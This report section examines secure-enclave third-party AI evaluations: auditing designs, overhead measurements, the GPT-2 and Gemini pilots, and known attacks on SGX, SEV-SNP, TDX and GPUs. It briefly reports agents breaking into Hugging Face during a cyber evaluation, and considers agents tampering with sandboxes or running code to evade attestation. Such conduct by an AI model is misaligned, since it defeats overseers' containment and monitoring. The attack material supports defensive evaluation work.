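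### Designs for looking inside

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It also reports a gap between what is possible and what anyone has implemented. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

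Tlaie and Farrell distinguish several levels of access and treat protecting outputs as part of the problem. Role-based release fits this approach well. The auditor's analysts might see intermediate signals inside the secure environment, while the regulator gets a signed conclusion and the public gets a summary. The analysts could still remember or photograph what they saw, so this works only for signals the developer is willing to show them.

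*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, proposes a more complete architecture with three parts. The architecture is meant to detect suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that the developer tried but failed to fully remove.

- Confidential computing hardware protects the model and the test.
- An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the auditor analytical signals without revealing the raw weights.
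- A governed egress pipeline limits how much of the model anyone could extract from the outputs.

The paper also describes three ways to divide control of the hardware. It calls the hardware layer ready for production, but says the interface still needs to be built and tested.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for the enclave company Tinfoil, describes a similar design from Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. The design offers the auditor four functions. The last column of the table suggests what might safely leave the enclave for each.

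| Function | What an auditor could do with it | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Check whether the model's internal state shows that it recognises a test | The accuracy of a small classifier |
| Representation steering | Change the activations and see whether a hidden ability appears | The number of answers that changed |
| Expert-routing analysis | See which experts handle dangerous topics | A yes or no to a question fixed in advance |
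| Input gradients | Search for prompts that break the safeguards | The number of successful attacks |

Searching with input gradients produces working attack prompts. The developer needs them to repair the model, but anyone else who obtains them could use them on the public version.

Some internal tests need very little data. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes code that saves only one layer's activation for the last token. For the example model, this would take about 16 kilobytes per prompt, or 16 megabytes for all 1,000 prompts, 50,000 times less than saving everything. A classifier inside the enclave could then reduce each 16-kilobyte activation to one mark.

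Open-ended research is much harder to limit. Goodfire found that analysing a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more readable features, takes billions of tokens, while smaller models need tens of millions. The auditor would have to train the autoencoders inside the enclave. Once trained, they would contain a good deal of information about the model, so the developer could reasonably refuse to let them out.

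*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* includes a threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks. Any interface of this kind carries the risk that an auditor will choose each request after seeing the last result. A hundred harmless-looking requests may together reveal something that no single one does. The interface therefore has to track how much information it releases across the whole audit, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each kind of signal. Bits are easy to count, but weighting a hint about the architecture takes judgment. Trask and colleagues list software that masks the model's internal architecture as future work.

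### What it costs to look inside

Pour Demain tested its approach on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. The published account is by McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company sells the platform used in the test. They report that confidential mode increased running time by 33 to 38% when the auditor's tools were attached.

The tools came from vLLM-Lens, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute that plugs into the inference server vLLM. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the library supports probes (classifiers that read activations), steering, and activation oracles. It also works on models spread across many GPUs, which older tools often don't handle well.

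McCann-Sayles and Verma's table mixes figures from two models. It marks only 6.7% and 33.4% as results for GLM-5.1, and the others appear to come from a second model that the post doesn't name, so the 38% in the headline range probably isn't a GLM-5.1 figure.

| Configuration | Second model, normal mode | Second model, confidential mode | Time added, second model | Time added, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
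| Standard vLLM, CUDA Graphs on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Standard vLLM, CUDA Graphs off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM-Lens, CUDA Graphs off | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

vLLM-Lens can't use NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs, the remedy that worked so well in Asad and Grunseid's tests. CUDA Graphs records the commands for a whole step in advance and submits them together. vLLM-Lens relies on hooks, small pieces of Python that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and replaying a recording doesn't run the Python. The server therefore has to send every command separately, and each one incurs the extra overhead of crossing into the GPU in confidential mode.

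The middle row of the table shows that the hooks add little overhead. With CUDA Graphs off and no hooks, confidential mode already added 33.1%. Turning CUDA Graphs off matters more to an auditor, because it made the second model about 3.6 times slower even in normal mode. Going from standard vLLM in normal mode to vLLM-Lens in confidential mode made that model almost five times slower, and most of the slowdown did not come from the enclave.

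Much of this slowdown looks avoidable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping CUDA Graphs on for the layers without hooks. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) goes further by building the capture step into the recording by default, so activations can be saved without the slow mode. Someone would need to measure how well this works in confidential mode, where copying the activations out of the GPU adds its own delay. Speed-ups can also backfire in that mode. In a paper hosted by the confidential computing company Phala, one of vLLM's default scheduling methods saves about 3 milliseconds per step in normal mode but adds about 4 in confidential mode.

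The figures also need some caution. McCann-Sayles and Verma say confidential mode typically adds 5 to 7% overhead to ordinary use, but *EnclaveX* found throughput overheads of 35.0 to 62.8% on an H200, depending on the batch size. The GLM-5.1 test probably also left traffic between GPUs unencrypted, as is normal when eight H200s share a confidential virtual machine. And because the model's weights are public, the test measured speed without having to protect a valuable secret.

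OpenMined calls these the first public measurements of their kind and says the obstacle to deep audits is no longer "physics or economics". It has an interest in saying so, because it makes PySyft and has since hired Alejandro Tlaie, who did the research. The claim seems right for an audit with 1,000 prompts, which could run overnight even at a fifth of the normal speed. It seems doubtful for audits that require training tools on billions of tokens. At 100 tokens a second, 3 billion tokens would take about a year, and Goodfire needed tens of thousands of tokens a second to make its work practical.

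### Agents and the open internet

An AI agent works in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents are hard to test in a sealed enclave because each use of an outside tool sends data out before the test is over. If each of 1,000 tasks takes 100 web requests of up to 1,000 bytes, the requests could carry 100 megabytes in total, enough to hold the auditor's entire prompt file 33 times. An agent may also leak a secret question without any hidden code, by typing it into a search engine when looking for help.

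The enclave software that Trask and colleagues describe removes or tightly restricts outbound messaging, which rules out most live browsing. The auditor could instead put the test environment inside the enclave, with copies of websites, a code repository and a few target computers. This suits programming tasks and many hacking exercises, although it gives the two sides a lot more software to check. Tasks that depend on live information or on dealing with real people would still need outside access. A filter could pass their requests to a short list of approved sites, but its rules would need as much thought as the test.

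An enclave is also the wrong tool for containing a dangerous agent. It prevents outsiders from seeing what runs inside, but does little to stop a program inside from using any network connection it finds. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation the previous month. A test like that needs strict network isolation whether or not it runs in an enclave. The enclave may make supervision harder, because the secrecy that protects the test also hides the agent's actions from people who might stop it.

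Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help here, because if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or the program running the test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. But ordinary attestation measures software only as it loads, so an agent that altered a running program in memory could leave the original measurement unchanged. To catch that, the audit program would need a separate monitor that can stop the test and that the agent can't reach.

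## What happened when it was tried?

OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft, has twice helped an AI developer and outside evaluators run a joint test inside a GPU enclave. The 2024 test, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), used public files in place of the parties' secrets. In 2026 OpenMined worked with Google DeepMind and two evaluators on a test where the model and the prompts were real secrets.

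PySyft is an open-source Python library that lets one organisation run code on another's data without receiving a copy. Beers and Toner describe a 2023 project in which outside researchers used it to study how Dailymotion, a French video site, recommends videos. The researchers wrote their code using mock data, and the company reviewed it and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The company could run the code on its own server, without an enclave, because the researchers were willing to show it their questions. The later pilots added an enclave so that evaluators could keep their prompts secret.

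### The 2024 rehearsal

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement together. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI had released publicly years earlier, in place of its own models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

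Each side set up a small cluster of servers to hold its file and a mock version of it. The enclave was a confidential container on Microsoft Azure that used AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. The two sides also had to change firewall rules so that their clusters and the enclave could reach one another. The evaluation then had four steps.

1. A researcher inspected the mock model and mock dataset.
2. The researcher wrote the evaluation code in Python and submitted it with rules about its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it.
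3. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and the rules, and signed their approval. They could check the enclave's attestation themselves, and a shared log let them see every action in the project.
4. The two clusters sent the real files to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. People spent the other 27 minutes or so proposing, reading and approving, for a test with five questions. Beers and Toner give a much looser figure of "under two hours" for the same exercise.

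Neither number is a good guide to a real audit. The 71 seconds would grow with a larger model and more prompts, although Trask and colleagues attribute most of the delay to immature software. The 27 minutes excludes the time each organisation spent getting permission to take part. The report lists approval time as one of its measures of success but gives no figure.

In the pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's entire architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but most developers of frontier models would not accept it. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code. The team planned to hide the architecture through deferred execution, in which the researcher writes instructions for a model without having its code, and the enclave later applies them to the real model. The team also warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal proprietary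 details.

The report argues that nobody had to trust the cloud provider, because attestation services verified the enclave. But Microsoft, which supplied the machine, also ran one of the two services and so judged part of the evidence about it. NVIDIA ran the other. The report adds that anyone could run such a service, though users would then have to trust whoever did. Both sides used public files in this trial, so misplaced trust would not have exposed any secrets.

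### Real secrets on both sides

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier project that tested encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google cloud service. They claim a first only for the combination of a frontier-class proprietary language model and another organisation's closed benchmark.

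AVERI, the auditing institute, ran the first of two evaluations with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons says the full benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. AVERI used a selection from the reserve set, which contains prompts that no model has ever processed. The selection covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote the prompts had signed confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons didn't share the prompts widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards. The technical report doesn't give the number of prompts AVERI used.

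The Singapore AI Safety Institute followed with its own private prompts, designed to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues say very little else about this test, and they describe the set-up only for AVERI's test.

That set-up used Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for running an agreed program inside a confidential virtual machine. The machine had an Intel processor with TDX and one H100. Its software included PySyft, Google's libraries for running Gemini, and NVIDIA's attestation tools. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same computer, so it could receive prompts without a network connection.

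The workflow was similar to the 2024 one but added the redaction rule described earlier. A tool called syft-restrict was meant to check the hidden code against the agreed list of functions. Each side would read the visible code and the tool's signed confirmation, then approve the run through PySyft. The mock files became optional because the other side may only need to know a standard interface for sending prompts to a language model.

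Trask and colleagues suggest that each party might run the PySyft client in a notebook such as Google Colab, which runs on Google's servers. If an evaluator loaded its prompts there before encrypting them, they would be on Google's machines in plain text, outside the enclave, which could defeat the purpose of the workflow. The report doesn't say where AVERI ran the client. An evaluator testing a Google model should run it on its own computer.

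### What the evaluators had to take on trust

The redaction scheme didn't fully work. Checking Google's hidden code against the agreed list would have required running Gemini with only components from open-source libraries, and the team judged this too large an engineering task for the project. As a result, AVERI could neither read some of the code that handled the prompts nor check it with the tool. Google's side told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Trask and colleagues don't say whether the Singapore institute also accepted it.

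Neither pilot allowed the developer to keep its code secret and also show the evaluator that the code was safe. In the 2024 pilot, the developer could not hide the model's architecture from the evaluator. In the 2026 pilot, Google could keep its code secret, but only because AVERI gave up the right to check all of it.

The operating system was a smaller problem. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

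Google also ran the verifier, so its services both signed and checked the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires evaluators to trust the company more. They also describe a better arrangement, in which each participant checks the evidence for itself.

This weakens their main argument for enclaves, which is that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break the guarantees, and customers can usually assume the two have little reason to do so. In this case, though, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from whom the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. And if the evaluators relied only on Google's verdict, Google could have issued a false one without Intel's help.

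The machine was in a Google data centre, under Google's physical control. None of the participants' accounts describes AVERI, the Singapore institute or anyone else from outside Google inspecting it.

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This seems a fair description of normal operation, and nothing published suggests that Google tried to see the prompts, but it is too strong as a claim about what Google could do. A dishonest developer in Google's position could have hidden something in the unreadable code or falsified the attestation. Both would require deliberate tampering, whereas an ordinary API can expose prompts to the developer just because someone left logging on. The pilot therefore protected the prompts quite well against accidental exposure, which is a large part of the contamination problem, but less well against a developer determined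 to cheat.

Whether that is good enough depends on the prompts. If some of the AILuminate reserve set leaked, MLCommons could retire those prompts and write new ones. If classified questions about biological weapons leaked, a government couldn't fix the problem by replacing them, because the harm would come from someone reading them. Isaac and colleagues say the method will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Those are also the cases where still having to trust Google would be hardest to accept.

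### How hard a test it was

Google took less risk than the phrase "real secrets" suggests. Its weights stayed on its own cloud throughout, so it never had to decide whether to send them to a machine someone else controlled. The prompts were the only secret that moved onto the other side's hardware. The pilot therefore gives developers little evidence about how safe their weights would be during an audit on a regulator's or a rival's machine.

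The model was also an undemanding choice, and "frontier-class" is a generous description of it. Google called it the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family at release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025, thirteen months before the announcement. By July 2026 Google had introduced a successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026).

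The model's age hardly affects what the pilot proved about the method, because an enclave handles old and new weights in the same way, but its size matters more. The model ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what the trillion-weight example needs for its weights alone. With only one GPU, the team did not have to match reports from several GPUs to one machine or protect traffic between them. They name clusters of many H100s or B200s with encrypted connections as their next step.

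Both evaluations were black-box tests, and nobody tried to examine Gemini's internals. The evaluators could have collected the same kind of answers through Google's ordinary API under a promise not to log anything. Isaac and colleagues say that such promises and contracts have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. The enclave added some evidence that Google was keeping the promise.

### Results, costs and who paid

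Nobody has published a safety score for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from either evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter that summarises AVERI's account of the pilot, reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public knows that the method ran, but not whether the model passed. Keeping the result private is reasonable for a trial of the method, although a regulator would need a result it could read and rely on.

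Trask and colleagues put the enclave's slowdown at less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, and they report neither a measurement of their own nor what the machine cost. They think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Human work also took up most of the time in the 2024 pilot, but Trask and colleagues give no figure comparable to the pilot's 28 minutes. A record of how many weeks the lawyers and reviewers needed would be more useful to anyone planning an audit than another measurement of GPU speed.

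Participants in both pilots wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Such an indicator would save time, but it would also hide who ran the verifier, which was the most important thing for an evaluator to ask about in the Google pilot.

MINT Research quotes AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, as saying that AVERI took no payment for its work. The institute refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind. OpenMined thanks Coefficient Giving for funding its work on secure evaluation over several years, and lists Google among its early funders. Of the technical report's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. The report openly describes the pilot's weaknesses, but all 30 authors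 belong to organisations that took part.

### "Double-blind" in a different sense

In the Google pilot, "double-blind" means that neither side could see the other's files. AVERI's staff knew whose answers they were grading, and Google knew that a test was taking place. The term comes from clinical trials, where it means instead that neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them know who is getting the treatment and who is getting a placebo. This stops their expectations from influencing the results.

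The pilot did not protect against bias from graders who expected Gemini to do well or badly. An enclave could also do this by giving several models the same prompts and showing graders the answers in random order, without the models' names. This would be most useful for hazards such as hate speech, where two careful graders may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable.

### The US agreement with OpenMined

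NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released in March, announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI). A CRADA is a contract that lets a federal laboratory do research with an outside partner. OpenMined and CAISI will use PySyft and its successors to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential.

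NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement doesn't commit any developer to providing a model, and it sets no deadline. The only specific example it gives is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, so the project may protect companies' internal data as much as model weights. The technical report on the Google pilot five months later doesn't list the center among the participants.

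The table compares the joint evaluations. It leaves out the *Attestable Audits* prototype and Pour Demain's speed test, which used public models, so no developer had a secret to protect.

| Evaluation | Model | Secrets at stake | Hardware | Host | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | None; public model and five public CAMEL-bio rows | AMD SEV-SNP with an H100 | Microsoft Azure | Black-box test, with the architecture visible | Completed in 28 min 3 s, including 1 min 11 s of transfer and computation |
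| AVERI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google's weights and serving code; unused AILuminate prompts | Intel TDX with one H100 | Google Cloud | Black-box | Completed; confidential report to Google, no public score |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google's weights and serving code; the institute's own prompts | GPU enclave, no further details published | Google Cloud | Black-box | Completed; no public score |

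## How have enclaves been broken from software?

The pilots are weak evidence of how well an enclave resists theft, because nobody tried to steal anything during them. Security researchers have extracted secrets from SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX without physical access to the hardware. Most of their attacks assume that the attacker controls the host's operating system or hypervisor, which is fair because an enclave is supposed to protect its contents from the host.

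### How a shared processor leaks

An enclave has its own memory, but it shares the rest of the processor with the host's software. The host can use the shared parts to learn about the enclave's work or interfere with it.

- Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. When the enclave loads something, it pushes other data out. A program on the same processor may notice that its own data now takes longer to fetch, which shows what part of the cache the enclave used.
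- Speculative execution means that the processor guesses what a program will do next and works ahead. It discards the work if the guess was wrong, but traces stay in the cache, sometimes of data the program had no right to read.
- Page faults occur when a program needs a block of memory, or page, that isn't available. The host manages these pages, so it can withdraw some of them and see when the enclave asks for each one.
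- Interrupts let the host pause the enclave, in some attacks after every single instruction, and take a measurement each time.
- Voltage control lets the operating system save power. If it sets the voltage too low, the processor makes mistakes, and a faulty cryptographic result can reveal the key.

In the example model, page faults could reveal the prompt token by token if the main processor looked up each token's weights. Each of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary has its own row of 8,192 weights, which at one byte each fills exactly two 4,096-byte pages, so a host that could see the page requests could identify the token. A GPU normally does this lookup in its own memory, where the host can't see it. But the main processor still has to split the text into tokens first, and the pattern of that work may reveal something about the words.

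*SoK: SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022) surveys the attacks on SGX. One attack, CopyCat, recovered a signing key from a single run by counting the enclave's instructions. According to the survey, the usual defence, code whose timing and memory use don't depend on the secret, is mostly limited to cryptography, and other programs need methods with more overhead, such as always running both branches of a decision.

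### Intel SGX

The most damaging attacks on SGX read data that the processor had left in its caches and internal buffers. Foreshadow, SGAxe and Downfall did this through speculative execution. ÆPIC Leak was simpler, because the processor's interrupt controller returned old data to anyone with permission to read from it. Plundervolt instead used the processor's voltage controls to cause errors inside the enclave.

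| Attack | Access needed | What it gave the attacker | Fix and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | A program on the same machine | Enclave memory, including attestation keys | Microcode; public about seven months after the report to Intel |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Administrator rights | Cryptographic keys, from faulty results | Update that locks the voltage controls; six months |
| SGAxe (2020) | Control of the operating system | Attestation keys | Microcode in June 2020, over four months after Intel's first advisory |
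| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Administrator rights | Leftover enclave data, including keys | Microcode and new enclave software; eight months |
| Downfall (2023) | A program on the same processor core | Data from other programs, virtual machines and enclaves | Microcode; nearly a year |

Microcode is low-level software that the processor loads when it starts, so Intel could repair chips it had already sold. Some repairs reduced performance, and the fix for Downfall could slow some heavy workloads by up to 50%.

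### Confidential virtual machines

SEV-SNP and TDX protect whole virtual machines, but the hypervisor still schedules them, delivers their interrupts and manages part of their memory. Researchers have used each of these powers to attack SEV-SNP, AMD's design. In the table, Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD processors. SEV-SNP first appeared in the Zen 3 server chip, EPYC Milan.

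| Attack | Access needed | What it gave the attacker | Fix and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (2023) | Hypervisor | Power to undo the virtual machine's recent memory writes | Microcode for Zen 3; about seven months |
| EntrySign (2025) | Administrator rights on the host | The attacker's own microcode on the processor | Microcode; 12 weeks |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Hypervisor | Control of the memory ownership table at start-up | Firmware updates; bulletin in October 2025 |
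| StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor, with two threads sharing a core | Power to divert the virtual machine's programs | Microcode from mid-2025 |
| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Full access to memory; forged attestation | Firmware; three to four months |
| BREAKFAST (2026) | Hypervisor | Debug mode on protected machines; forged attestation | Public seven and a half months after the report |
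| BadFuse (2026) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | The root secret behind attestation | AMD sees no need for action |

CacheWarp and StackWarp interfere with a virtual machine while it runs. CacheWarp can undo a memory write. If a program has just recorded that a password was wrong, erasing that record can let the attacker in. StackWarp depends on simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one processor core. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StackWarp* that leaving simultaneous multithreading on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees.

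RMPocalypse, Fabricked and BREAKFAST exploit how the machine sets up its protection. SEV-SNP keeps a table of each memory page's owner, which the hardware checks on every access. A small security processor fills in the table when the machine starts. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that boot firmware, which AMD tells customers not to trust, could misdirect the security processor's writes so they never reached the table. The processor then reported that protection was on, even though the hypervisor could read and change everything.

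The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* bulletin lists the fix as released on 26 November for its newest server chips and on 15 December for another series. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (2026) reports that the attack was made public in April 2026 and that it worked every time.

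*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) then presented a second attack that misuses the same internal connections, this time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 and without changing the boot firmware. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and required no knowledge of the victim's software. The paper treats the two attacks as part of a class, so more may follow. The 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic ran on SEV-SNP and presumably had at least some of these flaws, although its files were public.

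EntrySign was a flaw in signature checking that let an administrator load their own microcode onto AMD processors, which should accept only microcode that AMD has signed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025), AMD received the report on 25 September 2024, the fix came on 17 December, and the public learned of the flaw the following February. AMD says a virtual machine can confirm through its attestation report that the host has the fix.

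Some attacks use information that attestation doesn't cover. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites one in which the host inserts code into the protected operating system through the tables that describe the machine's hardware. The operating system runs small programs from these tables, but the launch measurement doesn't include the tables. An audit program would pass attestation and still run the host's code.

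A malicious host can also exploit ciphertext side channels. AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so a host that watches the encrypted memory can tell when an earlier value returns to an address. Researchers have used this to recover the inputs of neural networks. Recent AMD chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

TDX has a shorter record of attacks. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 security review by Google and several later papers, including TDXploit (2025), on single-stepping and cache attacks, and TELESCOPE (2026), which leaked data by reading performance counters on a neighbouring core. The Google DeepMind pilot used TDX, but TDX is not necessarily the safer design. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's version of the AMD mechanism they had broken, but gave up because it is proprietary and undocumented. AMD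 has published much more of its firmware, which makes its flaws easier to find.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen secret

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory gets that enclave's secrets. If those secrets include an attestation key, the attacker can also pass off fake enclaves as genuine. *SGAxe* demonstrated this by using an earlier memory-reading attack on the enclaves Intel supplies for signing reports, which hold such a key.

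In an audit, a thief with stolen attestation keys could pass the developer's checks from an ordinary computer. Van Schaik and colleagues built an emulator that runs commercial SGX programs outside SGX and uses extracted keys to pass attestation.

The damage also spreads beyond the machine that lost its key, because most services accept any genuine chip from the manufacturer. SGX made this worse with a group signature scheme that let a processor prove it belonged to a group of Intel chips without showing which one it was. This protected users' privacy but made it hard to notice when thousands of reports came from one stolen key.

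AMD tried to limit such thefts by tying the key to the firmware version. Each chip has a secret root seed, and the seed for firmware version v comes from hashing the root repeatedly:

S(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

Firmware version 20 receives a seed made by hashing the root secret 235 times, and version 21 receives one made by hashing it 234 times. Version 21 can hash its seed once more to get the seed for version 20, but version 20 can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 21. An attacker who breaks the old firmware therefore can't pretend to run the new version, as long as the root secret isn't exposed.

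Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors using software alone. They first got an old firmware version to run their code, an attack they call MilanLaunchy. Then they exploited missing write protection on the fuses that hold the seed (BadFuse). With the seed, an attacker can sign a valid attestation report for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* bulletin calls the first step a legacy attack that updates have blocked since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that no action seemed necessary because that step depended on the first. This reply would satisfy a customer who controls the machine and keeps it updated, but it is much less convincing for an enclave, where the host is the suspect. A dishonest host can reinstall the 2021 firmware, take the seed, and afterwards claim to be up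 to date, so an audit should not use Milan.

### What happened to services that relied on SGX

An SGX machine stays vulnerable to a known flaw until the fix is installed, which has often been slow. SGX is designed not to rely on the operating system to update the processor, so Intel sent its fixes to motherboard makers, who had to test them and publish new boot firmware for each product. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six serious flaws across six motherboard makers. It took about 52 days after a flaw became public for half the product lines to have an update. Owners then often had to install it by hand, and many probably never did.

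AMD's process has a similar gap. AMD (2026) says in its May bulletin that its release dates show when the firmware went to server manufacturers, and tells customers to ask those manufacturers for the update.

Van Schaik and colleagues also broke two commercial services. One was Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs inside SGX so that nobody can see their data. The researchers registered their own server with the network and used recent flaws, including the one behind ÆPIC Leak, to extract a 32-byte seed. Every enclave on the network shared that seed, so it could decrypt the private data of every program. They tested this only on their own transactions. The network's tokens were then worth about $150 million.

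The other service was PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. Intel's attestation service reported some users' processors as out of date, but PowerDVD accepted them because rejecting them would have lost customers. The researchers used known attacks on an out-of-date processor to extract its attestation keys, and then obtained the keys that decrypt the discs.

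An audit can avoid PowerDVD's mistake fairly easily because it needs only one or a few machines and can wait until they have every update. Secret Network is more worrying because Intel had not yet changed its attestation rules to exclude processors with the flaws, so even a strict check would have let the researchers' server in. The network also made its own mistake by protecting everything with one seed. A developer should encrypt the weights with a new key for each audit, so that a key stolen from one machine is useless elsewhere.

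### What language models leak

Language models create additional leaks because they write one token at a time. Chat services usually send each piece of an answer as soon as it is ready, and encryption hides the content of these messages but not their length. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used the lengths to reconstruct 29% of AI assistants' answers and to infer the topic of 55%. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses the size and timing of messages to identify conversations on a chosen topic. It worked well on most of the 28 models they tested.

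Red-teaming is more exposed to traffic analysis than an audit with a fixed program, which has no stream of messages to analyse. Red-teaming prompts and answers pass through the host's network all day. If the host could tell that an auditor was asking about nerve agents, and how long the model's replies were, it would know a good deal about the test. The enclave can prevent most of this by holding each answer until it is complete, padding it to a standard size, and sending it at a fixed time.

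The host can also learn about the results by timing the GPU. Suppose a refusal takes 40 tokens and a full dangerous answer takes 500. If the program handles one prompt at a time, the host can tell the two apart by how long the GPU is busy. Before anyone released the score, it could work out roughly how many prompts the model refused, and which ones by their position in the file. Running prompts in large batches and in random order would blur the pattern. Generating 500 tokens every time and discarding anything after the end of the answer would nearly remove it.

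Speed also reveals something about the architecture. To generate a token, the GPUs must read all the weights they are using. Eight B200s can read about 64 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights of a one-terabyte model would take about 16 milliseconds. If the model produces a token about every 2 milliseconds on a single prompt, it probably uses no more than about an eighth of its weights for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do. Anyone can measure this more roughly through a public API, so the leak matters most for models that the developer hasn't released.

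### What researchers have found in NVIDIA's GPUs

Few outsiders have examined confidential GPUs in depth. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) could list only potential attacks on the H100 because NVIDIA was still developing the software. The most detailed analysis is still a later one by Gu and colleagues, who found no way to read the weights or the prompts.

Researchers found weaknesses in several of the six routes they traced between the main processor and the GPU. When a program frees GPU memory, for instance, the driver sends signed but unencrypted commands to erase it, and the signal that the erasing has finished is unprotected. A host could watch the process or tamper with that signal, so switching the server off after an audit would be a sensible precaution. On another route, the host can reach the command queues for one of the GPU's security engines, although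 a signature check may stop the engine from running altered commands.

The most important route for an audit is the one that carries weights and prompts. It runs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how the data is protected, and they marked the route's security as unknown. They also tested only a single H100, which leaves the multi-GPU systems that a frontier model needs largely unexamined.

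The GPU can't be safer than the virtual machine that configures it and sends it the weights and prompts. An attacker who breaks SEV-SNP with Fabricked therefore doesn't need a flaw in NVIDIA's hardware.

### What a supervised audit would prevent

An audit can be much stricter than a public cloud service. It may last only days, on a machine that does nothing else, with people from both sides present. These precautions would block most of the attacks above:

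- Keep other customers off the machine. Foreshadow and Downfall could start from an ordinary program, and most known attacks on GPUs assume that attacker and victim share one.
- Let both sides watch the installation of the boot firmware and hypervisor from agreed files, then disconnect remote management. CacheWarp, Fabricked and BREAKFAST all require control of this software.
- Turn off simultaneous multithreading, which StackWarp depends on.
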